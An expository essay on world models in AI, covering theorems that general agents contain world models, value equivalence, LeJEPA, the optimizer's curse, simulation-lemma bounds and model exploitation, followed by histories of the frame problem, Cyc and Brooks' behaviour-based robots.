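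But the mapping can be constant. Someone who wants a dark room can close the shutters every morning whatever the weather. The outcome is perfectly predictable and the policy is deterministic, so the policy would count as a model of the weather, even though nobody could tell from the shutters whether it is raining. An outcome can also have zero entropy and be bad, such as a car ending up in the same ditch every time.

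### Reading a model from an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind set out to prove something closer to the claim that a capable agent must have a world model. They define a world model as an estimate of the environment's transition probabilities with bounded error, and ask when an agent's behaviour is enough to determine one.

The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. The probability that an action leads from one state to another never changes, and the agent can see the state and get from any state to any other. The agent receives a goal and the history so far, and returns one action without any randomness. Goals are built from simple sub-goals, such as being in a certain state next or reaching it eventually. A goal can chain sub-goals in sequence and can offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine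 through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The *depth* of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

The agent can be imperfect. If its failure rate is *δ*, its probability of achieving each goal up to depth *n* must be at least (1 − *δ*) times the best possible agent's. For example, if the best possible agent achieves a goal half the time and *δ* is 0.2, this agent must achieve it at least 40 per cent of the time.

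The proof works by giving the agent either-or goals and watching its first action. Suppose an outsider wants to know the chance that the bridge is open, which is really 0.9. The outsider gives the driver a goal that covers ten trips by route A and can be met in two ways:

- sound the horn first, and then find the bridge open at most *k* times; or
- flash the lights first, and then find it open more than *k* times.

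The first action commits the driver to one of the two options. With *k* = 8, the first option succeeds with probability 0.26 and the second with probability 0.74, so an optimal driver flashes the lights. With *k* = 9, the probabilities are 0.65 and 0.35, so the driver sounds the horn. The driver switches at the median number of openings, which is 9 here. The outsider subtracts a half and divides by ten to get an estimate of 0.85. With a hundred trips, the driver switches at 90 and the estimate is 0.895.

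A less reliable driver can switch in the wrong place, but the failure rate limits how far off the switch can be. At a failure rate of 0.2, the driver must still give the same ten-trip answers. At 0.5, the driver may still flash the lights at *k* = 9, because 0.35 is more than half of 0.65. The estimate could then be 0.95.

If *p* is the true probability of a transition, the error of the estimate is at most

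$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For the bridge, with *p* = 0.9, this gives:

| Failure rate | Depth 101 | Depth 1,001 | Depth 10,001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.042 | 0.013 | 0.004 |
| 0.5 | 0.060 | 0.019 | 0.006 |
| 0.9 | 0.134 | 0.042 | 0.013 |

Longer goals make up for frequent failure. An agent that achieves goals of depth 1,001 only a tenth as often as the best agent has the same error bound as an optimal agent at depth 101. When *δ* is small and *n* is large, the error shrinks faster, roughly as *δ*/√*n* + 1/*n*.

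The bound is much less informative about rare events. For a transition that happens once in a thousand tries, the bound for an optimal agent at depth 101 is 0.0045, more than four times the probability itself. The theorem therefore does not require the agent to know whether an accident happens once in a thousand trips or never, a difference that matters if the accident is serious.

An agent with only one-step goals may have a world model, but its choices don't have to encode one. Richens and colleagues proved that even optimal behaviour on goals that the very next state must satisfy puts no limits on any transition probability. Suppose two routes use the same bridge and a driver must cross today. Either route is optimal whether the bridge is open 1 per cent of the time or 99, so the driver's choice doesn't reveal how often it is open.

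The accompanying experiment used a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The researchers trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour, ten agents for each amount, and questioned them with a simplified version of the procedure. For the agents with the most training, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.066 at depth 10 to 0.031 at depth 600. For the agents with the least training, it fell only from 0.171 to 0.155, presumably because longer questions cannot correct what an agent has learned wrongly. Every agent failed some goals completely, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the method still worked on average.

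However, all these agents were model-based, so each learned a transition model from its data and planned with it. The procedure recovered the probabilities without looking inside the agents, which shows that the extraction works, but the experiment doesn't show a model-free agent acquiring a world model.

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents. The theorem supports them if "model-free" means that the finished agent contains no information about how its world works. It doesn't rule out model-free training, which might produce an implicit world model along the way. The result also depends heavily on the choice of goals. Real robots aren't asked to find a door open at most 37 times in a hundred, and an agent that handles all such requests well has more or less shown that it knows the probability. However, the proof needs only a small family of goals,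 and Richens and colleagues expect that other families would also work.

### Random choices and hidden states

Real agents often act partly at random and rarely see the whole state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, February 2026) extends the theorem to both cases. For agents that randomise, the failure rate must be below one half, because an agent that tosses a coin between the two options always gets at least half the best possible success rate, yet its choices reveal nothing. Below that limit, the error still falls in proportion to 1/√*n*, though the bound is looser.

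Cifuentes also found simpler goals that are enough to estimate *p* when the agent is deterministic. An outsider can ask whether the driver would rather bet on the bridge being open *r* times in a row or closed once. At *p* = 0.9, the probability that the bridge is open 21 times in a row is 0.109, and for 22 times it is 0.098. The probability that it is closed once is 0.1. An optimal driver therefore bets on open when *r* is 21 and on closed when *r* is 22, from which the outsider can infer that *p* is between about 0.897 and 0.901.

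The result for hidden states holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that the goals refer to the true states and have no deadline. After its first action, the agent can wander at random and will eventually make all the required attempts, possibly without noticing. Only the first action requires a real decision, and the agent needs the probability to choose it correctly. A penalty for delay might make the result false. If the goals referred to what the agent observes, an agent that can't tell states apart could be optimal and know nothing about the states behind its observations. Goals about observations seem closer to how people train most systems, since trainers can only reward what gets recorded.

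### Models that are false but good enough

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, started from the other end and asked how much a model can get wrong without harming the plans made with it. Let *v(s)* be an estimate of the total reward still to come from state *s*. Planners improve such estimates with an update that adds the next reward to the average value of the next state:

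$$(\mathcal{T}_\pi v)(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\,r + \gamma\, v(s')\,\right]$$

Here *π* is the policy and *γ* is a factor below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Two models are *value equivalent* for a set of policies and a set of functions *v* if they give the same updates for every policy and function in those sets.

The true chance that the bridge will be open tomorrow is 0.9, but a false model puts it at zero. The false model and the true one still make the same predictions about every plan that avoids the bridge. For example, if the driver always takes route B, tomorrow's trip takes 35 minutes whether the bridge is open or closed. The true model predicts 0.9 × 35 + 0.1 × 35 = 35 minutes, and the false one predicts 0 × 35 + 1 × 35 = 35 minutes.

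Suppose the driver now checks the bridge each morning and takes A when it is open, which takes 20 minutes. The true model predicts an average of 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 35 = 21.5 minutes for this plan, while the false model still predicts 35. If a 25-minute taxi can be booked the night before, a driver relying on the false model will book it and take 3.5 minutes longer on average. The false model was good enough for choosing among the first set of plans, but it led to a worse choice when the driver considered another.

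Grimm and colleagues proved that each added policy or function can only shrink the set of acceptable models. If every policy and every function is included, only the true model is left. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 1,900 independent transition probabilities. Requiring a model to agree with the environment on ten independent functions, for policies that cover all the actions, leaves at most 1,000 free dimensions.

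They also compared value-equivalent models with models fitted to predict transitions as accurately as possible, on small tasks such as moving between rooms, catching a falling object and balancing a pole. The value-equivalent models generally led to better policies. In the room and catching tasks, their advantage was greatest when the models had little capacity, because they used less of it on irrelevant details.

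An agent with one fixed objective doesn't need a model that is accurate in every respect. *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) requires a model only to give the correct value of each policy. Many models can meet this requirement even when it covers all policies, and planning with any of them gives an optimal policy. These models can be wrong about details that never affect the reward, such as the background of an image.

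This is compatible with the theorem of Richens and colleagues. Their agent has to handle goals about any transition, so every transition is relevant. The accuracy a model needs therefore depends on how many different things its user will want. A model fitted to one objective takes fewer resources to build, but it may fail when the goal changes.

### When a network recovers the true variables

A *latent world model* predicts a compressed internal description of the next state rather than its pixels. The network learns this description during training, so it might mix the world's real variables together so thoroughly that they can't be identified. In *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) proved conditions under which this does not happen for LeJEPA, one method of training such descriptions.

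The theorem assumes that the world has hidden variables *z*, such as the angles of a robot's joints, and that an unknown process turns these into images. LeJEPA trains a network to turn each image into a list of numbers. The training makes the lists for related images, such as consecutive video frames, as similar as possible. It also makes the lists as a whole follow a standard Gaussian distribution, a bell curve in every direction, which stops the network from giving every image the same list.

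The guarantee needs a world in which the hidden variables are independent of one another, keep the same distribution over time, and change by the addition of random noise. They must also be Gaussian, with each step following

$$z' = \rho z + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\eta$$

where *η* is fresh noise and *ρ* is the correlation between one moment and the next. In that world the best possible network outputs the true variables up to a rotation or reflection. Any distortion makes consecutive descriptions less alike. If *ρ* is 0.9, a plain copy of a variable has a correlation of 0.9 from one moment to the next, its quadratic part has 0.81 and its cubic part 0.73, so training favours the plain copy. Klindt and colleagues also proved the converse, that within this class of worlds no distribution except the Gaussian gives the guarantee. They checked the proofs in the proof-checking language Lean, taking standard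 background results as given.

In simulations that met the assumptions, the method recovered up to 4,096 variables almost perfectly. A more informative test used images of a simulated arm with two joints. When the joint angles varied as the theorem requires, a linear formula linking the true angles and the learned description explained 95 per cent of the variation. The overall figure never exceeded 50 per cent when the images showed the same arm moved by an agent pursuing goals. Purposeful movement keeps returning to a few positions, and it broke several of the theorem's assumptions at once. Recordings of people and working robots presumably have the same problem.

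Two later papers narrow the result further. *Beyond Gaussian Worlds* (2026) shows that the Gaussian's special role does not extend to all variables that wrap around, such as angles and rotations. *DSReg* (2026) points out that after a rotation each recovered number may still be a mixture of several true variables, and aims to recover the true variables one by one.

The mixture is harmless for some planning. Klindt and colleagues proved that the best plan stays the same if rotation doesn't change the cost function, as with straight-line distance to a target, and the planner knows the correct effects of actions. LeJEPA does not supply those effects. The mixture does matter for an objective such as "keep the temperature at 20 degrees and ignore the humidity", which depends on which variable is which. Such an objective still requires ontology identification, perhaps with a few labelled examples.

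### An extractable model may be neither readable nor easy to learn

Richens and colleagues say they prove that a world model exists in the agent's policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. Extracting that model would also be impractical in a large environment. Their small environment has 2,000 transition probabilities, one for each combination of state, action and next state, and the procedure needs a separate series of questions to recover each one. A world described by a hundred yes-or-no facts has about 10³⁰ states, far too many for anyone to ask all the questions or read the answers.

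Richens and colleagues suggest that extracting an agent's world model could help people supervise an agent that knows more than they do. But the procedure also needs a list of states in advance, and the agent must already understand goals that refer to those states. In the guarded diamond example, someone would have to know that the agent had taken the goal to be about the diamond and not the camera image.

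Richens and colleagues infer from their theorem that training a general agent is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of its world, and possibly much harder. This supports the view that builders cannot avoid the modelling problem, but it doesn't show that modelling is harder than search or specifying an objective. It also gives no estimate of the data or computation required. Nor does the guarantee for LeJEPA, which describes the best possible network given unlimited data. In experiments by Klindt and colleagues, recovery came abruptly after a plateau of a few hundred to a few thousand training steps, and their theorems do not predict when this will happen.

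## Theorems on planning with an inaccurate model

Any model learned from limited data is wrong somewhere. Forecasts made with it have its typical error, but a planner compares many candidate plans and acts on the one with the best predicted outcome, which is often one the model overestimates. Several theorems describe how much this can reduce the planner's performance.

### The best-looking plan usually looks better than it is

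Suppose a navigation service compares a hundred routes that all take 35 minutes. Its predictions are right on average, but each has a random error with a standard deviation of 5 minutes. The service picks the route with the shortest predicted time, which will typically be about 22.5 minutes. The driver then arrives about 12.5 minutes later than predicted, even though none of the predictions was biased.

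Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, gave this effect its name. They showed that people who take value estimates at face value and choose the highest should expect disappointment, even if the estimates are unbiased. The size of the effect depends on the number of candidates. Suppose every candidate is truly worth 0 and the prediction errors are independent and follow a standard normal distribution. A formula from Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, then gives the average amount by which the model overrates the winner:

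| Candidates | Average overrating, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 |

The overrating grows slowly with the number of candidates, and more slowly when their errors are correlated. If the errors of any two candidates have a correlation of 0.9, the overrating for a hundred candidates falls from 2.5 to 0.8.

The driver in this example loses no time despite the wrong forecast, because every route takes 35 minutes. When the candidates really differ, part of the winner's apparent lead is real, and *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) shows how to calculate that part. If real differences and errors are equally large, half of the lead is real. The best-looking of a hundred candidates then appears 3.5 standard deviations (of the errors) better than average but is actually 1.8 better. With a thousand candidates the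 figures are 4.6 and 2.3, so the longer search still finds a better plan. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to their paper, also report that the expected disappointment shrinks as the options' true values differ more.

More search can make the choice worse when the model's errors are larger for some candidates than for others. Suppose the service has the exact time for route B, 35 minutes. It also considers back roads that take 40 minutes, and its predictions for those have a standard deviation of 5 minutes. A single back road looks faster than B with probability 0.16. With ten back roads, the probability that at least one looks faster is 0.82. With a hundred it is almost certain, and the service then picks a road that takes the driver five minutes longer than B.

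*SAFER* (Qu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in self-driving cars. Records of competent driving contain few unusual manoeuvres, so a model trained on them is unreliable at predicting the results of such manoeuvres, and the planner tends to pick the ones whose value the model overestimates. Errors in an objective can have the same effect, as when a reward model scores certain answers too highly.

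Smith and Winkler's remedy is to adjust each estimate towards what one would have expected beforehand, and to adjust less reliable estimates more. If all the estimates are equally unreliable and have the same prior expectation, this corrects the forecast but leaves the choice unchanged. With the back roads it can change the choice, because a prediction of 30 minutes for an unfamiliar road moves back towards 40. The method requires knowing how unreliable each prediction is.

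### Small errors add up over a long plan

The *simulation lemma* limits how far a policy's value in a model can differ from its value in reality. Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, proved the original version. For a world with *N* states and a plan of *T* steps, they showed that the model gives every policy's value to within *ε* if each transition probability is accurate to roughly

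$$\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{N\,T\,G}\right)^2$$

where *G* is the largest total reward possible in *T* steps. They stated this only as an order of magnitude. For their purpose it was good news, because the required accuracy rises only as a polynomial in the size of the problem, so a learner can reach it with a manageable amount of experience.

Their learning algorithm also had a safeguard against overrated plans. It relied on its estimates only for states it had visited often enough. In its model, every transition to any other state led to a dead end with no reward, so imaginary rewards in those states could not raise a plan's score. When no plan within the known states was good enough, the algorithm looked for one that would quickly reach an unknown state.

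Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give the form that is now usual. Suppose the model has the right reward function, each step's reward is between 0 and 1, and *γ* is the discount factor that gives later rewards less weight. Let *δ* be the largest error the model makes in the probability of any event at the next step. A model that puts the chance of an open bridge at 0.89 when it is 0.90 has a *δ* of 0.01. For any policy, with value *V* in reality and *V̂* in the model,

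$$|V-\hat V| \le \frac{\gamma\,\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

(Lobel and Parr measure the error in a way that makes it twice *δ*, so their version has an extra 2 in the denominator.)

With *γ* = 0.99 and *δ* = 0.01, the bound is 99. The best possible policy earns 1 at every step, for a discounted total of 100, and the worst earns 0. With a one per cent error per step, the classic lemma therefore barely constrains a policy's value.

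The bound is too high because its proof counts a new one per cent of misplaced probability at every step. After a hundred steps it has counted all the probability as misplaced, and it goes on counting. In fact, each step can misplace at most one per cent of what the model still has right, so after a hundred steps at least 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 per cent, is still right. By keeping track of this overlap, Lobel and Parr proved that

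$$|V-\hat V| \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\delta)}$$

which gives 49.7 for the same numbers. Nobody can improve on this without further assumptions, because they also constructed a case that reaches it. Imagine a machine that earns 1 for each day it runs. In reality it never breaks, but the model gives it a one per cent chance each day of breaking for good. Its true value is 100 and its predicted value is 50.3.

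A planner can lose more than this, because it may underrate the best policy and overrate the one it chooses. Lobel and Parr show that its loss is at most the sum of those two errors, which here could be as much as 99.5. A small extension of the machine example gives a loss closer to that figure. Suppose the owner can run the machine on a slow or a fast setting, and both earn 1 a day until it breaks.

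| Setting | True daily chance of breaking | Chance in the model | True value | Predicted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0 | 1.00% | 100 | 50.3 |
| Fast | 1.99% | 0.99% | 33.7 | 50.5 |

The planner chooses the fast setting and loses two-thirds of the possible value, even though the model's predictions for the next day are never off by more than one percentage point. Most of the loss comes from the long horizon. With a discount of 0.9, which makes the first ten days or so matter most, the planner would lose about 15 per cent from the same errors.

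### Models that rank policies in opposite orders

The planner went wrong in this example because the model and reality put the two settings in opposite orders. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) bases its definition of model exploitation on such reversals. Let *J* with a subscript be the value of a policy under a given transition model. Two transition models *T* and *T′* are *exploitable*, for a given task and set of policies, if the set contains policies *π* and *π′* such that

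$$J_{T}(\pi) > J_{T}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{T'}(\pi') > J_{T'}(\pi)$$

If *T* is reality and *T′* is the learned model, a planner choosing between these two policies would pick the worse one. Under this standard, errors in the values don't matter as long as the policies are ranked correctly.

The theorems exclude two cases. A model is *trivial* if it gives every policy in the set the same value, and two models are *equivalent* if they rank all the policies identically. The paper's title is a little stronger than its theorems, because an inaccurate model can be equivalent to reality. The model that put the chance of an open bridge at 0.76, when the true chance was 0.99, still ranked route A above route B, so it was equivalent to reality for a driver choosing only between those routes.

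The first theorem covers *non-stationary* policies, which can act differently in the same state at different times. If a planner can use all of them, every pair of models that are neither trivial nor equivalent is exploitable. If two models disagree but never rank two policies in opposite orders, one must rank some pair of policies as tied while the other does not. The proof turns this tie into a reversal by mixing a little of a third policy into one of the two. This breaks the tie in the direction opposite to the other model's ranking, which stays the same if the amount is small enough.

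Most planners and learning methods use *stationary* policies, which follow one fixed rule for each state. The same conclusion holds for any set of these that contains some policy together with all the slight variations on it. Each policy can be pictured as a point on a map, with its action probabilities as coordinates. If value rises fastest to the north under one model and to the east under the other, a small step north-west raises value under the first and lowers it under the second, so the points before and after the step are a misranked pair. Such a step exists whenever the two directions differ. If the directions agree throughout even a small region, the models must rank all stationary policies identically, because a policy's value is a ratio of polynomials in its action probabilities, and the values of such a function in one region determine its values everywhere.

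Limiting the planner to a short list of policies can prevent it from exploiting errors in its objective. Joar Skalse and colleagues proved in 2022 that for any objective and almost any finite list of policies, there is a different, non-trivial objective that never reverses the order of two policies on the list. It may, for instance, rank as equal two policies that the original distinguishes. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that there is no such general guarantee for transition models.

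Its counterexample has two rooms and two buttons, with a reward for pressing the left button in the left room or the right button in the right room. There are three policies: always press the correct button, always press the wrong one, and always press the left one. The first earns the full reward at every step and the second earns nothing, regardless of how the agent moves between rooms. The third falls somewhere in between, because the agent is equally likely to start in either room. All transition models therefore rank the three policies identically, so no two models can differ in ranking without a reversal.

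This disproves the guarantee, but only with a case where no model could mislead a planner. It doesn't show that short lists are usually dangerous, though the machine's two settings show that they can be. It is still unknown which finite lists allow a model to differ from reality without any reversal.

### Exploitation as a special case of reward hacking

Skalse and colleagues had defined reward hacking in the same form, but with two objectives instead of two transition models. In the same world, one objective ranks *π* above *π′* and the other ranks *π′* above *π*. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that every case of model exploitation can be rewritten as a case of reward hacking.

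The construction keeps the true transition model and defines a new objective. The reward for each combination of state and action is the number of times *π′* reaches it under the true model, with later visits discounted, minus the same count for *π*. This rewards whatever *π′* does more often than *π*, so the new objective ranks *π′* above *π*, the reverse of the original objective's ranking.

Running the machine slowly gives a discounted count of 100 working days, while running it fast gives 33.7 working days and 66.3 broken ones. The new objective therefore assigns a reward of −100 to each day of running slowly, +33.7 to each day of running fast, and +66.3 to each day that the machine stands broken on the fast setting. This objective ranks the fast setting higher, but no owner would write it. It also reproduces the model's mistake for this one pair of policies only, and calculating it requires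 the true transition model. The theorem formally relates the two problems, but it doesn't mean that someone with a bad forecast can fix it by working on the objective.

The reverse conversion is impossible in general. Suppose one objective gives a reward of 1 for each press of the left button and the other gives a reward of 1 for each press of the right button, regardless of anything else. The two objectives rank the policies "always press left" and "always press right" in opposite orders, which is reward hacking. But neither policy's value depends on what happens after a press, so no change to the transition model can reverse their order under either objective. In this example, a planner with the wrong objective would choose badly even with a perfect world model.

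### How much a reversal matters

These theorems prove that the model ranks at least one pair of policies in the wrong order. They don't prove that a planner will choose the worse policy of such a pair, or that the two differ by much. One corollary extends the result to the set of all policies within a chosen margin of the best, so misranking isn't limited to bad policies. But if that margin is one per cent, measured in reality, then choosing the worse policy of a misranked pair in the set loses at most one per cent.

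*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* therefore adds a version with a tolerance *ε*, which counts a reversal only if both models separate the two policies by more than *ε*. The *safe horizon* is the longest effective planning horizon, 1/(1 − *γ*), at which the size of the model's error rules out such reversals:

$$H = \frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

If the tolerance is 1 (the most that a single step can earn) and the error is 1 per cent per step, the safe horizon is 11 steps. Reducing the error to 0.01 per cent extends the horizon to 101 steps. So planning about ten times as far ahead requires a model about a hundred times as accurate.

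The formula is exact for the worst case, but the reversals from a particular model can be much smaller. The paper gives an example with three states, a horizon of 10 and policies that differ in a single number. Two very inaccurate models, which misplaced up to 81 and 64 per cent of the probability, had largest reversals of 0.66 and 4.35. The theorem's upper bounds for these were 8.79 and 8.52. A third model, which misplaced up to 14 per cent, produced no reversals.

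In another respect, the tolerance makes the result sound safer than it is. In the machine example, the two settings differ by only 0.25 in the model, so with a tolerance of 0.3 the model and reality count as unexploitable, yet the planner still loses 66. A planner inside the safe horizon is protected by the model getting every policy's value right to within *ε*, which limits the loss to 2*ε*.

Many errors also cancel, which the worst cases don't take into account. Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?*, point out that a planner only compares candidates, so an error that raises all their predicted costs equally cannot change its choice. They shift and rescale the predicted costs to match the true ones as closely as possible, then take the largest remaining error. The true cost of the planner's choice exceeds that of the best candidate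 by at most twice this error. If the best candidate beats the second best by more than twice this error, the planner is certain to choose it.

Suppose three routes take 30, 35 and 50 minutes, and the service predicts 52, 53 and 72. Its errors are 18 to 22 minutes, about as large as the difference between the best route and the worst. But after it subtracts 20 from each prediction, no error is larger than 2 minutes. The route it chooses therefore can't be more than 4 minutes slower than the best one, and since the next-best route is 5 minutes slower, the service must choose the best.

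Lu and colleagues also found that more accurate predictions did not reliably lead to better choices in trained models. Further training reduced prediction error in all 18 combinations of model, task and training method they tried, but it significantly improved the choice of plan in only seven. To measure the errors that mattered, they had to carry out every candidate plan in a simulator, which a planner in the real world cannot do. Their guarantee is also hardest to satisfy near the end of a search, when the remaining candidates are almost tied. Choosing the wrong candidate does little harm when the candidates really are almost tied, but it can do serious harm when a bad plan only looks as good as the others. Search does find such plans in practice. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) reports that searching harder against a learned measure of success lowered the true return on every task but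 one.

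## Case histories of world models written as rules and programs

Theorems about a model's errors assume that the model already exists. For much of the history of AI, people built these models by writing down by hand what each action does.

### What an action leaves unchanged

In 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes tried to describe everyday actions in logic, precisely enough for a computer to prove that a plan would work. One of their plans was to look up a number in the phone book and dial it. The proof failed because their axioms didn't imply that people who have a telephone still have it after looking up a number. They had to add this as a separate assumption, and longer plans would need many more. The *frame problem* is how to describe what an action changes without listing everything it leaves unchanged.

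The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives an example with two rules: after someone paints an object, it has the new colour, and after someone moves an object, it is in the new place. Suppose somebody paints a red chair blue and then moves it from the house to the garden. The rules imply that the chair is in the garden, but not that it is blue, because they leave open whether moving a chair changes its colour. The obvious fix is to add two *frame axioms*, which state that moving an object doesn't change its colour and painting it doesn't change its position. With *M* actions and *N* properties, this takes almost *M* × *N* axioms. A household robot with 50 actions and 1,000 properties would need nearly 50,000 axioms to specify what its actions don't change.

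A shorter way is to assume that a property stays the same unless something is known to change it. Classical logic can't express this default, because in classical logic a new fact never cancels an old conclusion. The conclusion that the chair kept its color, for example, has to be withdrawn if someone adds that it landed in a pot of paint. Researchers therefore developed logics that allow cancellation, and soon ran into the Yale shooting problem. Somebody loads a gun, waits, and fires it at a victim. A logic that assumes as few changes as possible allows the story in which the gun stays loaded and the victim dies, but also one in which the gun becomes unloaded during the wait and the victim lives, because each story has one exception to the default.

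Later logics avoided this. One method writes a single rule for each property, a *successor state axiom*, that covers every action *a*:

$$\text{blue after } a \iff a \text{ paints it blue, or } \big(\text{blue before } a \text{ and } a \text{ does not paint it another colour}\big)$$

Moving the chair doesn't appear in the rule, so it can't affect the colour. The household robot now needs 1,000 rules instead of 50,000. Thielscher (1999), in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, points out that this solves only the problem of writing the rules down. A program may still have to apply all 1,000 after every action to work out that 999 facts haven't changed. His own axioms describe an action by what it removes from the state and what it adds, so the rest carries over without calculation.

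The Stanford Encyclopedia considers the technical problem more or less solved. But the rule for when an object is blue is correct only if its author thought of everything that can change a colour, including the pot of paint. The logic also doesn't specify which facts a robot should check. When the robot takes a cup from a cupboard, the teapot stays where it was, but a spoon in the cup moves too. Many programs updated only the facts that concerned the robot's goal, which works only until the robot needs to know where the spoon is.

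The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that rules for picking out the relevant facts in a context would need further rules for recognising the context, and so on without end. A useful machine can overlook some consequences, as people do, but its programmer still needs a way to decide which ones to leave out. Jerry Fodor added that even the default assumption that an action leaves most facts unchanged depends on the choice of vocabulary. He defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his fridge is switched on, so switching off the fridge changes a fact about every particle in the universe.

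### Cyc

Douglas Lenat started Cyc in 1984 to write the missing facts down, and developed it at MCC, a research consortium in Austin, Texas. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) explained in *CYC* that existing expert systems, programs built from specialists' rules, failed on problems their builders had not foreseen and took too much labour to extend. They expected a large base of general knowledge to help with both. A program stuck on a medical question could fall back on common sense, or borrow an idea from warfare by treating an infection as an invasion. New entries would become easier to add because an editor could copy a similar one and change the details.

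By 1995 the Cyc project had taken about a hundred person-years, and its staff had written roughly a million assertions about 100,000 concepts. *CYC* (Lenat, 1995) gives examples such as "You have to be awake to eat" and the rule that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table isn't a table.

*Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023), an account by Cyc's founder, describes how the staff found such facts by reading ordinary text and looking for what the writer had taken for granted. In a sentence about leading a horse into a barn "while its head was still wet", "its" refers to the horse. If "roof" replaces "head", "its" refers to the barn. To tell the difference, Cyc needs the facts that horses have heads and barns have roofs. The staff then generalised each fact as far as possible, for example to "animals have heads". Good generalisations saved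 a lot of work. Stating separately that each of the 10,000 most common kinds of living thing is distinct from the others would take on the order of a hundred million rules. The staff instead used the standard biological classification and one rule, that two groups have no members in common unless one is a subgroup of the other.

Nearly all these rules have exceptions, so Cyc treats them as true by default and weighs arguments for and against a conclusion. From six of them, Cyc can infer that a parent watching a daughter's first steps is smiling. A planner also needs to know how likely that conclusion is, because the probability could change which action is best. If each rule held 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all six would hold together only 74 per cent of the time.

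Cyc also had a search problem. General theorem-proving over so many assertions was far too slow, so the staff wrote more than 1,100 specialised reasoning programs, including one that balances chemical equations. When a new application ran too slowly, they asked human experts how they avoided the long chain of steps, and often wrote another program. Some of the project's effort went into using the knowledge rather than representing it.

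Lenat intended people to write Cyc's knowledge by hand only until there was enough to "prime the pump", after which Cyc would learn from text, beginning in the mid-1990s. In 1995 he thought this point was close, though he also recalled starting with little chance of success and no better alternative. By 2023 the project had taken 2,000 person-years. Liu (2025), in *Obituary for Cyc*, estimates that it had produced about 30 million assertions and cost about $200 million, and concludes that the predicted breakthrough never came. Staff added about 10,000 assertions per person-year up to 1995 and, on these figures, about 15,000 afterwards, a 50% increase that was far smaller than Lenat expected.

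Cyc found paying customers. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reports that it flagged a possible case of insider dealing by combining an organisational chart, which showed that two people had once sat next to each other, with a rule that people who sit together know each other. In *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus credits Lenat as the first to try really hard to make symbolic AI work. But Cyc has no record on public benchmarks, so it is hard to tell how much its common-sense knowledge added to what ordinary business software could do.

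In 1995 Lenat argued that statistics could not settle who "they" are in "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence." This was one of his reasons for writing everything in Cyc by hand, and it has turned out to be wrong. Language models trained on text now routinely handle such sentences without a hand-written base of common sense. Cyc's slow progress is therefore good evidence that common sense is hard to write down, but not that it is hard for a machine to acquire.

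### Consulting the world instead

Rodney Brooks thought robots didn't need a stored description of this kind. *Intelligence without Representation*, a historical study named after his 1991 paper, quotes his criticism of the traditional belief that a machine needs an objective model of the world, with separate objects identified and tracked over time. His group at MIT built robots from simple behaviours that connected sensors to motors more or less directly.

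One of these robots, Herbert, collected drinks cans from people's desks. It kept no record of where a can was, and no central program controlled when its hand grasped. The fingers closed when something broke an infrared beam between them. If somebody took the can away, nothing broke the beam and the hand stayed open. Herbert had no stored fact to correct, so the frame problem did not arise. Another robot, the six-legged Genghis, walked over rough ground without a map of it.

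Brooks later complained that critics had read him as rejecting every kind of representation. He objected to a central, general-purpose model, but allowed that a behaviour might use a partial one. His company, iRobot, applied similar ideas in the Roomba vacuum cleaner, which went on sale in 2002 and at first cleaned floors without a map. In 2015 iRobot introduced a Roomba that built a map so it could clean in an orderly pattern and return to unfinished areas after recharging. This agrees with the theorem of Richens and colleagues, under which an agent needs a model only for goals of more than one step. Dreyfus, though sympathetic to Brooks, wrote that the early robots "finesse rather than solve the frame problem".

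### Games, roads and simulated bodies

Hand-written models work very well in some domains. A chess program stores the contents of 64 squares and a few other facts, such as whose turn it is. A move changes a handful of these, and the rest stay in memory unchanged. McCarthy and Hayes noticed that in a programming language, a variable stays the same until an instruction changes it. The frame problem is therefore easy to solve when the programmer can list the variables and knows what each action does to them.

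Route planning needs a little more information about the world. People build the model from junctions, roads and travel times, and then measure the times. Closing a bridge changes a number already in the model. The model leaves out nearly everything else about a road, such as the colour of the houses, because it doesn't affect the travel time.

A *physics engine* does something similar for moving bodies. It represents a robot as rigid parts with masses and joints, and advances time in steps of a few thousandths of a second. For a part with mass *m*, position *x* and velocity *v*, under a force *F*, a simple version of one step is

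$$v' = v + \frac{F}{m}\,\Delta t, \qquad x' = x + v'\,\Delta t$$

The equations are centuries old and very reliable. The difficult part is modeling the forces, especially where surfaces touch, because friction, soft materials and worn gears are hard to measure and slow to simulate exactly.

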